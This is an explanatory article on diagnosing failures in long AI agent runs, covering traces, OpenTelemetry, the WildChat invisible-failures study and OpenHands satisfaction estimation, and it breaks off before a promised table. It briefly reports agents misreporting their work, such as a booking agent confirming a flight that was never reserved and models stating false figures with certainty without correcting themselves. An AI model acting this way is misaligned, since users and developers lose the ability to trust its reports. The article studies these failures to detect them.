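# Diagnosing failures in long AI agent runs when users give little feedback

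## Agent runs, traces and the stages of a diagnosis

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, querying a database, running code or sending a message. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent run is one attempt at a task, from the user's request to the final answer. A run can take dozens or hundreds of actions, but the user usually sees only the final answer. Most users don't report a bad answer, so developers have to find the failure and its cause in the stored record of the run.

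An agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, treats an agent as the harness and the model working together, so a bad answer can come from either.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, distinguish four kinds of information in each step of a run: the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action actually taken, and the observation the environment returns. The observation becomes part of the model's input at the next step, which is how an early mistake spreads. Runs that resolve issues in software projects often exceed 40 steps. The record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write),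 most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

### What a trace stores

The stored record of a run is called a trace, or often a trajectory in research papers. Anthropic includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the trace, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. The trace does not always show whether a run succeeded. For example, a flight-booking agent can confirm a flight in its final message when the database holds no reservation.

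OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for the company's agent dashboard, includes a recorded trace of one turn, the cycle of work that a user's message starts. The trace has an entry, called a span, for each agent, model response and tool call. A model-response span contains the model's input and output. A tool span contains the tool's name, the arguments and, when available, the result. Every span also has a start time, an end time and a status. The turn lasted 1 minute 37 seconds and used 252,468 tokens. The main agent handed parts of the job to two sub-agents, which ran in parallel for 24 and 21 seconds, and their spans are nested under the main agent's. The trace has 24 spans in total, for three agents, eleven model responses and ten tool calls. A step in Huo and colleagues' sense therefore usually takes up two spans, a model response and the tool call it requested.

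The model's reasoning is the least dependable part of the record. Anthropic's definition includes it, but OpenAI's examples of recorded model output are answer text and tool calls. Even when the reasoning is available, it is also text generated by the model and may not give the real cause of an action.

Many products collect traces through OpenTelemetry, which CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) describes as a vendor-neutral, open-source framework for metrics, logs and traces. The method comes from ordinary web software. Each span carries its own identifier, its trace's identifier and, unless it is the root, its parent's identifier (OpenTelemetry, *Traces*). A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the whole tree, even when the spans come from different machines. OpenTelemetry's naming rules for agent spans are still in development,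 and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported no official release as of August 21, 2026.

Default settings can leave out the information a diagnosis needs most. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording messages optional. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, exports nothing until the developer switches telemetry on. It then records durations and tool names by default, but not the content that the agent reads and writes. Leaving this content out is reasonable because it may include customers' private data, but a developer who keeps the default will later know that an agent queried a table but not what the table contained. The toolkit also drops telemetry without a visible error if the receiving server is unreachable, so a gap in the record does not mean that nothing happened.

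### An invented run: quarterly revenue

Suppose that on October 6 a finance manager asks an agent for the company's third-quarter revenue and the change from the second quarter. The run takes ten steps and 36 seconds.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the company's database for revenue tables | Two tables: a summary and a ledger | 3 s |
| 2 | Reads the notes on both tables | Summary: weekly copy, latest from September 18. Ledger: live | 2 s |
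| 3 | Queries the summary for July to September | 4.1, 4.3 and 2.6 million dollars | 4 s |
| 4 | Queries the summary for April to June | 12.0 million in total | 4 s |
| 5 | Adds the three months from step 3 | 11.0 million | 3 s |
| 6 | Computes the change between the quarters | A fall of 8.3% | 2 s |
| 7 | Opens the company's report template | The template | 2 s |
| 8 | Draws a bar chart | The chart | 6 s |
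| 9 | Adds the three months again as a check | 11.0 million, as before | 3 s |
| 10 | Writes a short answer with the chart | Nothing; the run ends | 7 s |

The September figure covers only the first 18 days of the month. The ledger has 4.6 million for September, which makes the quarterly total 13.0 million, a rise of 8.3% rather than a fall of 8.3%. The arithmetic after step 3 is correct but uses stale data, and the check at step 9 passes because it repeats the sum on the same numbers. The manager reads the answer and closes the window, but a satisfied manager would do the same, so this doesn't reveal the error.

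The database accepted the query at step 3 and returned three rows, so there was no error to log. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* requires software to leave a span's status unset when the operation ends without an error, and an unset status counts as success. Response times also look normal, because a stale table takes no longer to read than a fresh one.

Some agent failures do show up in monitoring charts. AWS's *Debugging production agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability* describes an agent that was instructed never to give up and got stuck repeating a percentage calculation. The error rate stayed at 0%, but the trace grew to 177 spans and the run took about 85 seconds, compared with the normal 1 to 5. An alarm on duration or token use would catch this failure but miss the revenue run, which isn't slow and doesn't use many tokens.

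The revenue run closely resembles an example in LangChain's *AI Agent Observability* (2026), in which a support agent gives a customer seven days to return an item although the current policy allows 30. Monitoring shows a completed request, but the trace shows that the agent retrieved a retired version of the policy. That example is also hypothetical, and LangChain sells tracing software. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies 22 real failures in the author's own personal-assistant system. In one, error messages leaked into the text that a model was supposed to summarise. The model turned them into an analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest.

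The failures in Wu's study lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed. Automated checks kept passing throughout, but Wu selected the incidents on that basis, so this isn't a finding. The more informative result is that a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, though that person was also the system's developer and had a good idea of what a digest should look like. The finance manager sees only a plausible number and has no reason to open a trace.

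### Noticing, locating, explaining and confirming

To diagnose the revenue run, a developer has to notice that it failed, find the step where it went wrong, explain why the agent took that step, and confirm the explanation. Huo and colleagues similarly separate whether an agent failed, why it failed and when failure became inevitable, and they treat the repair as further work. Separating the tasks matters because evidence that is good for one can be useless for another.

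Noticing a failure requires evidence about the result, such as a complaint from the manager or a comparison of the answer with the ledger. A thumbs-down helps only at this stage, because it is a single mark on the whole run and would look the same whether the fault lay in the query, the addition or the wording. It would also look the same if the figure were right and the manager merely disliked it. Anthropic's testing guide notes that this kind of feedback is sparse, skews towards severe problems and rarely comes with a reason.

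Locating the error requires a trace that includes the content of each step, and a standard to judge each step against. A reviewer who works backwards from the answer finds that step 10 agrees with step 6, and step 6 with step 5. The mistake shows up only at step 3, where the choice of table looks wrong when compared with the notes from step 2. If the trace stored only tool names and timings, steps 3 and 4 would both appear simply as four-second queries. Step 3 is the first mistake of the run, the earliest step that is wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. It is also the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In other runs, the first mistake and the decisive error can be different steps.

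After the reviewer has identified the step, at least three explanations are still possible. The model may have overlooked the date, the harness may instruct the agent to prefer summary tables because they take less computation to query, or the note on the summary may describe it as the official source of revenue figures. Each explanation calls for a different repair. To choose between them, the reviewer may need the harness's instructions, the model's reasoning if the trace includes it, and records from outside the run, such as the log of the weekly copying job. The diagnostic software in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal, Khare and colleagues, 2026) reports place and cause separately. For each failed run, it outputs a critical step and one of nine categories of root cause.

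Wu divides the cause further into a trigger that sets the failure off, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it from people. In the revenue run, the trigger is the copying job, which stopped after September 18. The amplifier is whatever led the agent to the summary, and the concealer is an answer that omits the date of its data. Restarting the copying job would correct this quarter's figure, but the agent would be just as likely to rely on the next stale table. Wu reports that every recurrence across the incidents traced back to a repair that had dealt only with the trigger.

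Confirming a diagnosis means changing something and running the agent again. *CausalFlow* (2026), a framework for debugging agents, intervenes on a single step and re-executes the steps that depend on it. In the revenue run, this would mean replacing the result at step 3 with the ledger's rows and letting the agent continue. An answer of 13.0 million would confirm the location of the error but none of the three explanations, because all three are compatible with that answer. To test the suspicion about the harness, a developer has to remove the instruction to prefer summaries and let the agent choose its table.

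Replays can also be misleading. Once the copying job resumes, the same request produces 13.0 million even without a repair, so a fair replay needs the stored tool results or a copy of the database as it stood on October 6. Agents also vary from run to run. Suppose the agent picks the stale table in 30% of attempts. After a useless repair, a single new attempt still has a 70% chance of being correct. Ten correct attempts in a row would happen only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power), so they would be much better evidence that the repair works. Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks offer only limited support for controlling or replaying this randomness.

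### Scoring signals and labels

Developers who cannot read every trace need signals that point them to the runs worth reading. Take 1,000 invented runs, of which 100 failed.

Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user gives deliberately, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a bug report. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10 of the 1,000 runs, and 8 of those 10 failed. An implicit signal is behaviour from which developers infer whether the user is satisfied, such as repeating the request, correcting or interrupting the agent, leaving, or keeping the output. Suppose also that users repeat the request within five minutes in 60 runs, 45 of which failed.

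Precision is the share of flagged runs that truly failed. It is 80% for the thumbs-down (8 out of 10) and 75% for the repeated request (45 out of 60). Recall is the share of failed runs that the signal flagged. It is 8% for the thumbs-down (8 out of 100) and 45% for the repeated request. A flag from either signal is about equally trustworthy, but a team that relied on the thumbs-down alone would miss 92 of the 100 failures. The overall share of correct verdicts would hide this problem, since a detector that never flags anything is correct on 90% of these runs.

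Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires estimating the number of unflagged failures, such as the revenue run, as well as checking the flagged runs. Reviewers usually make this estimate from a random sample of the unflagged runs. The repeated-request signal leaves 940 runs unflagged, 55 of which failed, so a reviewer who reads 94 of those traces at random should expect to find five or six failures.

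All of these figures depend on someone's verdict about which runs failed, and reviewers disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Let p be the share of cases on which they agree and e the share on which they would agree by chance; then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 traces and each mark 20 as failures. They agree on 88 of the traces, so p is 0.88. Two people who marked 20% of traces at random would both say "failed" in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "fine" in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so e is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Barke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their 170 failed runs, which people labelled by hand. A high kappa means that the labellers apply the same standard, but that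 standard may still be wrong. For example, two reviewers who read only step 10 of the revenue run would wrongly agree that it went well.

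## WildChat: failures that users do not mention

The finance manager in the revenue example closed the window without complaining. Measuring how often that happens requires judging the answers separately from the users' reactions. Potts and Sudhof (2026) did this for 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They call a failure invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Language models labelled 62,557 of the conversations as failures, of which 49,368 (79%) were invisible, 7,632 (12%) were visible and 5,557 (9%) were mixed.

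The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of just over a million ChatGPT transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting the collectors publish their chats without their names. The transcripts are ordinary chats, mainly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, rather than agent runs. Potts and Sudhof started with the 478,498 English transcripts. They removed immediate refusals and anything tagged in WildChat as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

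### Eight types of failure

Each author read 100 transcripts, and from this reading they drew up eight types of failure.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops replying while the request is still unmet |
| Silent mismatch | The model answers a plausible but different question, and neither side remarks on it |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
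| Drift | The answers move away from the user's original goal |
| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same output |
| Partial recovery | The user or the model catches an error, but the repair is incomplete |
| Mystery failure | The request went unmet, and no other type fits |

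A conversation can have several labels. The revenue run would probably count as both a confidence trap and a walkaway. An earlier version of the paper gives an example that is both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel. A user asks which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model answers Baltimore. When the user asks for numbers, it gives 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user then asks which city had the most homicides, and the model answers Chicago without mentioning its first answer. The user never objects, and the transcript doesn't show whether they noticed.

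The walkaway was the most common type. Only ten conversations were classed as mystery failures, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the list misses few types of failure. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the walkaway fits almost any failed chat that stops. The word "invisible" also describes some types only loosely. In a death spiral, the user may correct the model several times, which makes the failure visible. Such cases belong with the mixed failures, which the labels also cover.

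### How language models produced the labels

Potts and Sudhof first had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read each transcript and label it directly, but the two models disagreed too often. They then split the work into two stages. In the first, three models (these two and Claude Sonnet 4.6) tagged each turn with 63 possible signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the model acknowledging a correction. In the second, the labelling model read only a short report of those signals and decided whether the conversation had failed, how visible the failure was, and which types of failure applied. Opus and GPT-5.4 both labelled a test sample of 10,000 conversations using each method.

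| What the labellers read | Kappa, failure and visibility | Raw agreement | Kappa, failure types | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal report only | 0.84 | 94% | 0.81 | 94% |
| Transcript only | 0.62 | 86% | 0.52 | 84% |
| Both | 0.77 | 91% | 0.68 | 90% |

Potts and Sudhof had Opus label the full set from the signal report alone because that gave the highest agreement between the two labellers. But both labellers were reading the same summary, which left them much less to disagree about. Agreement fell when they could also see the transcript. The 0.84 is therefore evidence that two models draw similar conclusions from the same notes, and the 0.62 is a better guide to how far they agree about the conversations themselves. Neither score measures whether the labels match a person's judgment.

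The paper's defence is that checking a single transcript thoroughly can take a person a lot of research, and that Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the models it was judging. This is a good argument when the failure is a factual mistake, but it is less convincing when the issue is whether the user got what they wanted. In another example from the earlier version, a teacher asks for 75 words of directions for running a first staff meeting. The model writes generic directions that exceed the limit, and doesn't ask about grade level or subject. The paper treats this as a failure, but the teacher may have cut a sentence and used the directions.

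The earlier version also shows how much the ranking of failure types depends on the labelling method. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a list of 28 signals. Drift was the most common type in that version, which described the walkaway as "not especially prevalent". The invisible share barely changed between the versions, from 78% to 79%. A team could reasonably use the list of types but shouldn't rely on their ranking.

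Sudhof's only listed affiliation is the company Bigspin AI, and Potts is affiliated with both Bigspin AI and Stanford. According to TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?*, the company analyses conversations between people and AI to detect failures that standard monitoring misses, so it has a commercial interest in a high share of invisible failures. The paper's code and data are public, so others can check the count.

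### What the 79% measures

In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to complain. Almost any failure in these chats will therefore count as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the invisible share dropped to 50%.

Their figures imply that most of the invisible failures were in one-message chats, where the user wrote once and got one answer, although they concluded otherwise. If half of the failures in the longer conversations were invisible, the other half were visible or mixed. The whole sample has only 13,189 visible and mixed failures, so the longer conversations can contain at most about 13,200 invisible ones. That leaves at least 36,000 invisible failures, or 73% of all invisible failures, in the one-message chats.

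Users did not mention four in five failures, but in most of those cases they never wrote in the conversation again. When users did write again, they reacted to about half of the failures. The four-in-five figure therefore doesn't measure how often users overlook or tolerate failures. The unmentioned failures are still real, and a developer who waits for complaints will miss them.

Potts and Sudhof also say that a monitor relying on overt signals would catch just 12% of failures. That figure counts only the purely visible failures. Mixed failures should also contain some overt sign, so a monitor that detected every such sign could catch about 21% of failures.

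The claim that most failures are invisible is much safer from labeling errors than the claim that most conversations failed. False labels probably fall mostly on the invisible failures, because the user's reaction supports the label on a visible one. If half of the invisible failures were really acceptable answers, the invisible share of failures would fall from 79% to 65%, which is still a majority, but the overall failure rate would fall from 63% to 38%.

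Another problem is that many WildChat conversations start from the same prompt. For a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) labelled 26,958 conversations from an extended WildChat that runs to July 2025. Of these, 4,335 were variations of a prompt that went viral in 2023, which asks ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They all date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the sample from that period. The first study used conversations from the first year of that period, so it probably contains many of them too. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had to remove the same kind of prompt from the original WildChat before training models on it.

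These conversations don't represent ordinary use well. Potts and Sudhof note that the prompt seems to have worked badly with the models of the time, so it could add thousands of near-identical failures to the count. Also, a user who wants an image will naturally copy the text into Midjourney and judge the result there, so WildChat can't record their reaction.

### New answers to old prompts

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern would hold for better models. They took 2,000 one-message conversations and had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same prompts. Failure rates dropped substantially, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the mix of types was similar.

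The drop in failures is informative, but the invisible share isn't, because no user read the new answers. The experiment used only single messages because there was no valid way to simulate how a user would have replied. It therefore cannot show whether people today notice and report a larger share of failures. Using single messages also meant that failure types that need several turns, such as the death spiral, had almost no chance of appearing.

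The failure rate itself may be an underestimate. The labellers were much stronger than the models they judged in the old transcripts, but they lose that advantage when the answers come from Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. If a model states something false because it doesn't know better, a labeller of similar ability may well accept it.

### Which users complain

The follow-up used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort users by how skilfully they worked with the AI. After setting aside the Midjourney chats and a second unusual group, Potts and Sudhof found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The most skilled users attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, against 1.5 for the least skilled. They were also far more likely to react to failures, so 59% of the failures in their conversations were visible, compared with 12% for the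 least skilled.

Together, these percentages come to about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and about 3 for the least skilled. A team that investigates only complaints will mostly see the problems of expert users, who are a small minority in WildChat.

This result is partly circular. Behaviours such as refining answers over several turns raise a user's skill rating, and passive acceptance lowers it. A user who objects to a bad answer is therefore more likely to be rated as skilled, and the objection also makes an invisible failure visible. Potts and Sudhof ran a regression that controls for task complexity and conversation length, and skill still predicted visibility. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the regression can't separate skill from complaining, because the skill rating partly depends on whether users complain.

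The invisible share of failures may be different for agents. It could be higher because users see less of an agent's work, and the last step of a failed run can look correct on its own. It could also be lower because some failures are obvious, such as a program that doesn't run. Software development stood out for visible failures in the earlier version of the WildChat study, and users of coding agents can also interrupt a run or throw the code away. Neither the 79% nor the 50% should be used to estimate the share for an agent product without a fresh count.

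### Leaving without a word

Many users leave after a failure, but satisfied users leave too, so leaving is not a reliable sign of failure. Researchers who study web search call the satisfied case good abandonment. For example, someone looks up tomorrow's weather, reads the forecast on the results page and leaves without clicking on anything. A search engine that counted every such visit as a failure would penalise results pages that had answered the user's question.

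Chat users seem to behave in much the same way. Jin and colleagues classified the user messages in WildChat and found that only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, or about five such messages for every 100 opening requests. They attribute the low figure to users often ending the conversation once they are satisfied. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how many of the departing users were satisfied.

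What an exit is worth depends on how often it follows each kind of result. Let f be the share of runs that fail, a the share of failures after which the user leaves silently, and b the same share for successes. The chance that a run failed, given a silent exit, is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b).

Suppose that 20% of runs fail, and that users leave silently after 70% of failures and 60% of successes. Out of 1,000 runs, 140 of the 200 failures and 480 of the 800 successes would end in a silent exit. Failures would then make up 140 of the 620 silent exits, or about 23%. That is close to the 20% failure rate across all runs, so a silent exit gives a developer almost no evidence that a run failed. A reviewer who opened only the traces with silent exits would find nearly the same proportion of failures as one who picked traces at random.

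The result is very different if satisfied users usually do something else, such as approving a change or downloading a file. If only 10% of successes ended in a silent exit, there would be 80 of them against the same 140 failures, and the chance that a silent exit meant failure would be 64%. How much an exit reveals therefore depends largely on the product's design, and before using exits as a signal, a developer has to estimate b from runs that reviewers have checked.

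Silence can even be weak evidence of success. In the first WildChat study, 37,443 conversations had no failure. If none of them contained a complaint, adding the 49,368 invisible failures gives 86,811 conversations without a complaint. Of these, 57% failed, slightly below the 63% for the whole sample. The walkaway label doesn't contradict this, because a user leaving isn't enough to assign it. The labeller must also judge that the request was still unmet at that point.

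A user's later behaviour can be a better sign of failure than a silent exit alone. Continuing the first example, suppose that 30% of the users who left silently after a failure return within a day with the same request, but only 5% of those who left silently after a success do. The returning users then account for 42 failed runs and 24 successful ones, so the chance that a run failed, given a silent exit and a return, is 64%. To use this signal, a developer has to link separate sessions by the same user and recognise when differently worded requests ask for the same thing.

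### Retries and rephrasings

A repeated request is better evidence of failure than an exit because asking again takes effort. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the WildChat messages into five groups. Opening requests made up 27.07%, new requests 40.40%, repeated requests with feedback 26.51%, repeated requests without feedback 4.77%, and praise 1.25%. After the fifth turn, repeated requests with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages.

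Some of the feedback is specific enough to check. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay, received an answer of roughly 9,400 characters and replied "i said 2000 + word". A developer can count the words and see that the essay was too short.

The attempts without feedback are much less helpful. One user asked for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, then resent the same sentence with the word "Best" added. The user apparently wanted something better, but a developer can't tell whether the first prompts were too plain, too long or in the wrong style. In another conversation, a user asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more that were creative, and then for 20 more. Jin and colleagues count the last message as a new attempt without feedback, but it could equally come from someone who liked the list and wanted a longer one.

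The method makes such cases hard to separate because the classifier received the opening request and the later message, but not the model's answer in between. It could detect that two requests were alike, but could not determine whether the answer gave the user a reason to ask again.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked at whole conversations instead. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS, where people were mostly trying out and comparing models. They used one label for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong without correcting it, saying it is wrong and correcting it, and asking for missing information. Two authors independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message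 contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type.

Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages in WildChat and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, it was less common at the start, appearing in 43 of 74 second messages, but nearly as common later. Most of the feedback was negative. The high WildChat counts are hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' result that more than half of all follow-up messages there were new requests. The small sample may explain some of the gap, but the definitions probably explain more. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer fell short, although a user might make the same request after a good first draft. Anyone comparing retry rates between two products would need to know which requests each team counts as signs of failure.

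Finding the feedback automatically was difficult too. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label every message in the full conversations. Its precision was 61% and its recall 36%, so it missed nearly two thirds of the messages that contained feedback. On short extracts that always ended in feedback, recall was 69%. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current models would very likely do better. But the gap between the two tests suggests that a detector that performs well on selected examples can do much worse on a live stream in which many messages are ambiguous.

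Praise was also unreliable because users sometimes praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found this by reading the prompts that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than average. A team that counted praise as success would reward some of the behaviour it most wants to prevent.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of negative feedback could improve a model. They collected 20,000 conversations in which a user had criticised an answer, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each answer using the criticism, and trained two small models on the rewrites. For comparison, they also trained the models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to random prompts without seeing feedback. With the WildChat data, Vicuna-7B changed as follows.

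| Training | MT-Bench (80 short, human-written tasks) | WildBench (longer tasks from real users) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Rewrites using the feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The feedback helped on the short tasks but left the model worse than before training on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are more fully specified, and that a model trained to guess what users want but don't say may follow clear instructions less closely. Alternatively, the feedback may have been useful and the automatic grader, GPT-4, may have misjudged the answers.

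Jin and colleagues got better results from the same kind of data, but only after heavy filtering. They discarded any rewrite that an automatic scoring model rated below the original answer, along with pairs that looked low-quality. Their model gained 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it on a test built from WildChat users' own conversations.

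## OpenHands: estimating satisfaction when few sessions are rated

A developer can ask users directly whether they are satisfied, instead of inferring it from exits and retries. Few answer, so the developer has to estimate what the rest would have said. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, tried this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Their method, PULSE, collects ratings, trains a model to predict the missing ones, and uses both the actual and predicted ratings to compare versions of the agent. The study, first released in October 2025, covers about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions of everyday programming.

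Each time the agent finished a stretch of work, the chat window showed a prompt to rate its performance from one to five stars. Chen and colleagues chose this moment so that the rating would refer to a specific task that had just ended. If a user rated several stretches in one session, the researchers averaged the ratings. About 5% of sessions were rated, 1,747 in all, with an average of 4.07 stars. Only 12.75% of users rated more than one session, so it is hard to tell whether a high rating reflects a good session or a generous user.

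### Why most users don't give feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational AI, 11 of them experienced. After a bad answer, the experienced users mostly reworded or repeated the request. If that failed, they restarted the chat, tried another model or did the work themselves. The inexperienced users tended to give up, and several hadn't known they could give feedback.

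Sharma and colleagues identify four barriers to feedback. The model loses track of the goal, so correcting it feels pointless. Users can't easily check whether an answer is right. They struggle to put the problem into words, and often give the model too little detail to act on. Users also lose patience quickly. One participant stops giving feedback once the model "gets basic things wrong more than twice".

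These interviews were about written corrections, but a star rating takes one click, so trouble with wording can't explain why 95% of OpenHands sessions have no rating. The difficulty of checking the agent's work probably does matter, because a user who hasn't run the code yet has little basis for a rating. Users who rate before running it may be judging the agent's description of its work.

A better interface can improve the feedback people do give. In a second study, 20 people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a version that let them comment on individual passages and get help with wording. With the modified version, 91% of feedback messages specified what to change, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and the average message was more than twice as long. But 9 of the 20 still felt the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them, and they rated their productivity about the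 same with both tools. The participants had agreed to spend an hour on the study, so the result doesn't show that such tools would get a larger share of ordinary users to give feedback.

### Predicting the missing ratings

Chen and colleagues described each session with 15 features. Two are the sentiment and number of the user's messages, and a third is the type of task. Seven cover possible faults in the agent's work: misunderstanding the user, ignoring an instruction, too little analysis, too little testing, too little debugging, incomplete code and unrequested additions. The last five record whether the session included particular commands in Git, the tool programmers use to store and share versions of their code.

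A program counted the messages and detected the Git commands. GPT-5-mini labelled the rest from the user's messages alone, marking each fault they gave evidence of. The label "insufficient testing" therefore means that the user's words suggested insufficient testing. If the user doesn't notice a fault, the label will usually be missing. The revenue run would have had no fault labels, since the manager never mentioned the stale data.

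The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the real ratings, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. Language models that read the raw session without the 15 features did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23. These were 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better. Even the best correlation is weak. Squaring it shows that the forest accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings.

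Chen and colleagues single out early disengagement, frequent corrections and code pushes as useful early indicators of user satisfaction. A push sends code to a shared repository, and users have little reason to push code they think is bad. When Chen and colleagues asked language models to propose features from example sessions, the proposals included both user features but at most three of the five Git commands. A team that relies on a model to suggest signals could therefore miss some that are specific to its product.

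### Combining ratings with predictions

A predictor this weak can't replace the ratings, but it can adjust their average. The technique is called prediction-powered inference. For each version of the agent, the estimated satisfaction is

estimate = R + λ × (U − P).

R is the average of the real ratings, P is the average prediction for those same rated sessions, and U is the average prediction for the unrated ones. The weight λ sets how much the predictions count, and when λ = 0 the estimate is R. The method can tolerate a biased predictor because if the model predicts one star too many for every session, U and P both rise by one and the error cancels.

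Suppose that 150 ratings average 4.10, and that the model's predictions average 4.00 for the rated sessions and 3.80 for the unrated ones. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 4.10 + 0.5 × (3.80 − 4.00) = 4.00. This is 0.1 stars below the average of the actual ratings because the model predicts slightly lower ratings for the unrated sessions.

Chen and colleagues choose the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When unrated sessions far outnumber rated ones, the best weight is close to the slope from regressing ratings on predictions. If ratings rise by about half a star for each extra star predicted, the weight is about 0.5, and the predicted gap of 0.20 should count for only 0.10.

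The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track the ratings. Let n be the number of rated sessions, N the number of unrated ones and ρ the correlation. With the best weight, the width of the new confidence interval divided by the width of the old one is

√(1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)).

With 150 rated sessions, 3,000 unrated ones and a correlation of 0.29, this comes to 0.96. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the 95% interval shrinks from ±0.19 to ±0.18 stars. Collecting 13 more ratings would shrink it by the same amount.

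### Four comparisons between agent versions

Chen and colleagues used PULSE in four A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. They compared language models, tested whether showing the agent's plan helped, and raised the step limit in the agent's memory settings from 80 to 120. The table gives the estimated change in satisfaction, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

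| Change | Ratings only | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory limit from 80 to 120 steps | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Using the ratings alone, only the drop with GPT-5 is statistically significant (its interval excludes zero). When the predictions are added, the effects of the Claude upgrade and the visible plan are also significant. Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 on four of seven kinds of task, even though GPT-5 did better on six of the seven matching coding benchmarks.

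In the GPT-5 test, the fault labels made GPT-5 look better than Claude, but GPT-5's users were less satisfied. GPT-5-mini found signs of misunderstanding in 18% of GPT-5 sessions and 28% of Claude sessions, and signs of incomplete code in 35% and 46%, respectively. GPT-5's users also sent fewer messages per session (13.5, compared with 19.2 for Claude's users), and fewer of their sessions included a code push (45%, compared with 61%). Chen and colleagues conclude that users gave up earlier. If so, GPT-5-mini may have found fewer faults simply because there were fewer user messages in which to find a complaint.

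However, users can send fewer messages without being less satisfied. Users who saw the agent's plan sent an average of 13.2 messages per session, compared with 19.2 for those who didn't, and their satisfaction was, if anything, higher. The drop in messages could be due to chance (p = 0.07), or seeing the plan may have saved users from having to correct the agent.

### The claimed 40% gain in precision

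Chen and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by 39.5% on average, which the abstract rounds to 40%. Achieving the same narrowing with ratings alone would take almost three times as many ratings. With a correlation of 0.29 and twenty unrated sessions for each rated one, the standard formula gives a reduction of only about 4%. A 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.82.

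The paper's appendix has results for three predictors, which help explain the discrepancy. The last row here gives the result of applying the standard formula to each predictor's correlation.

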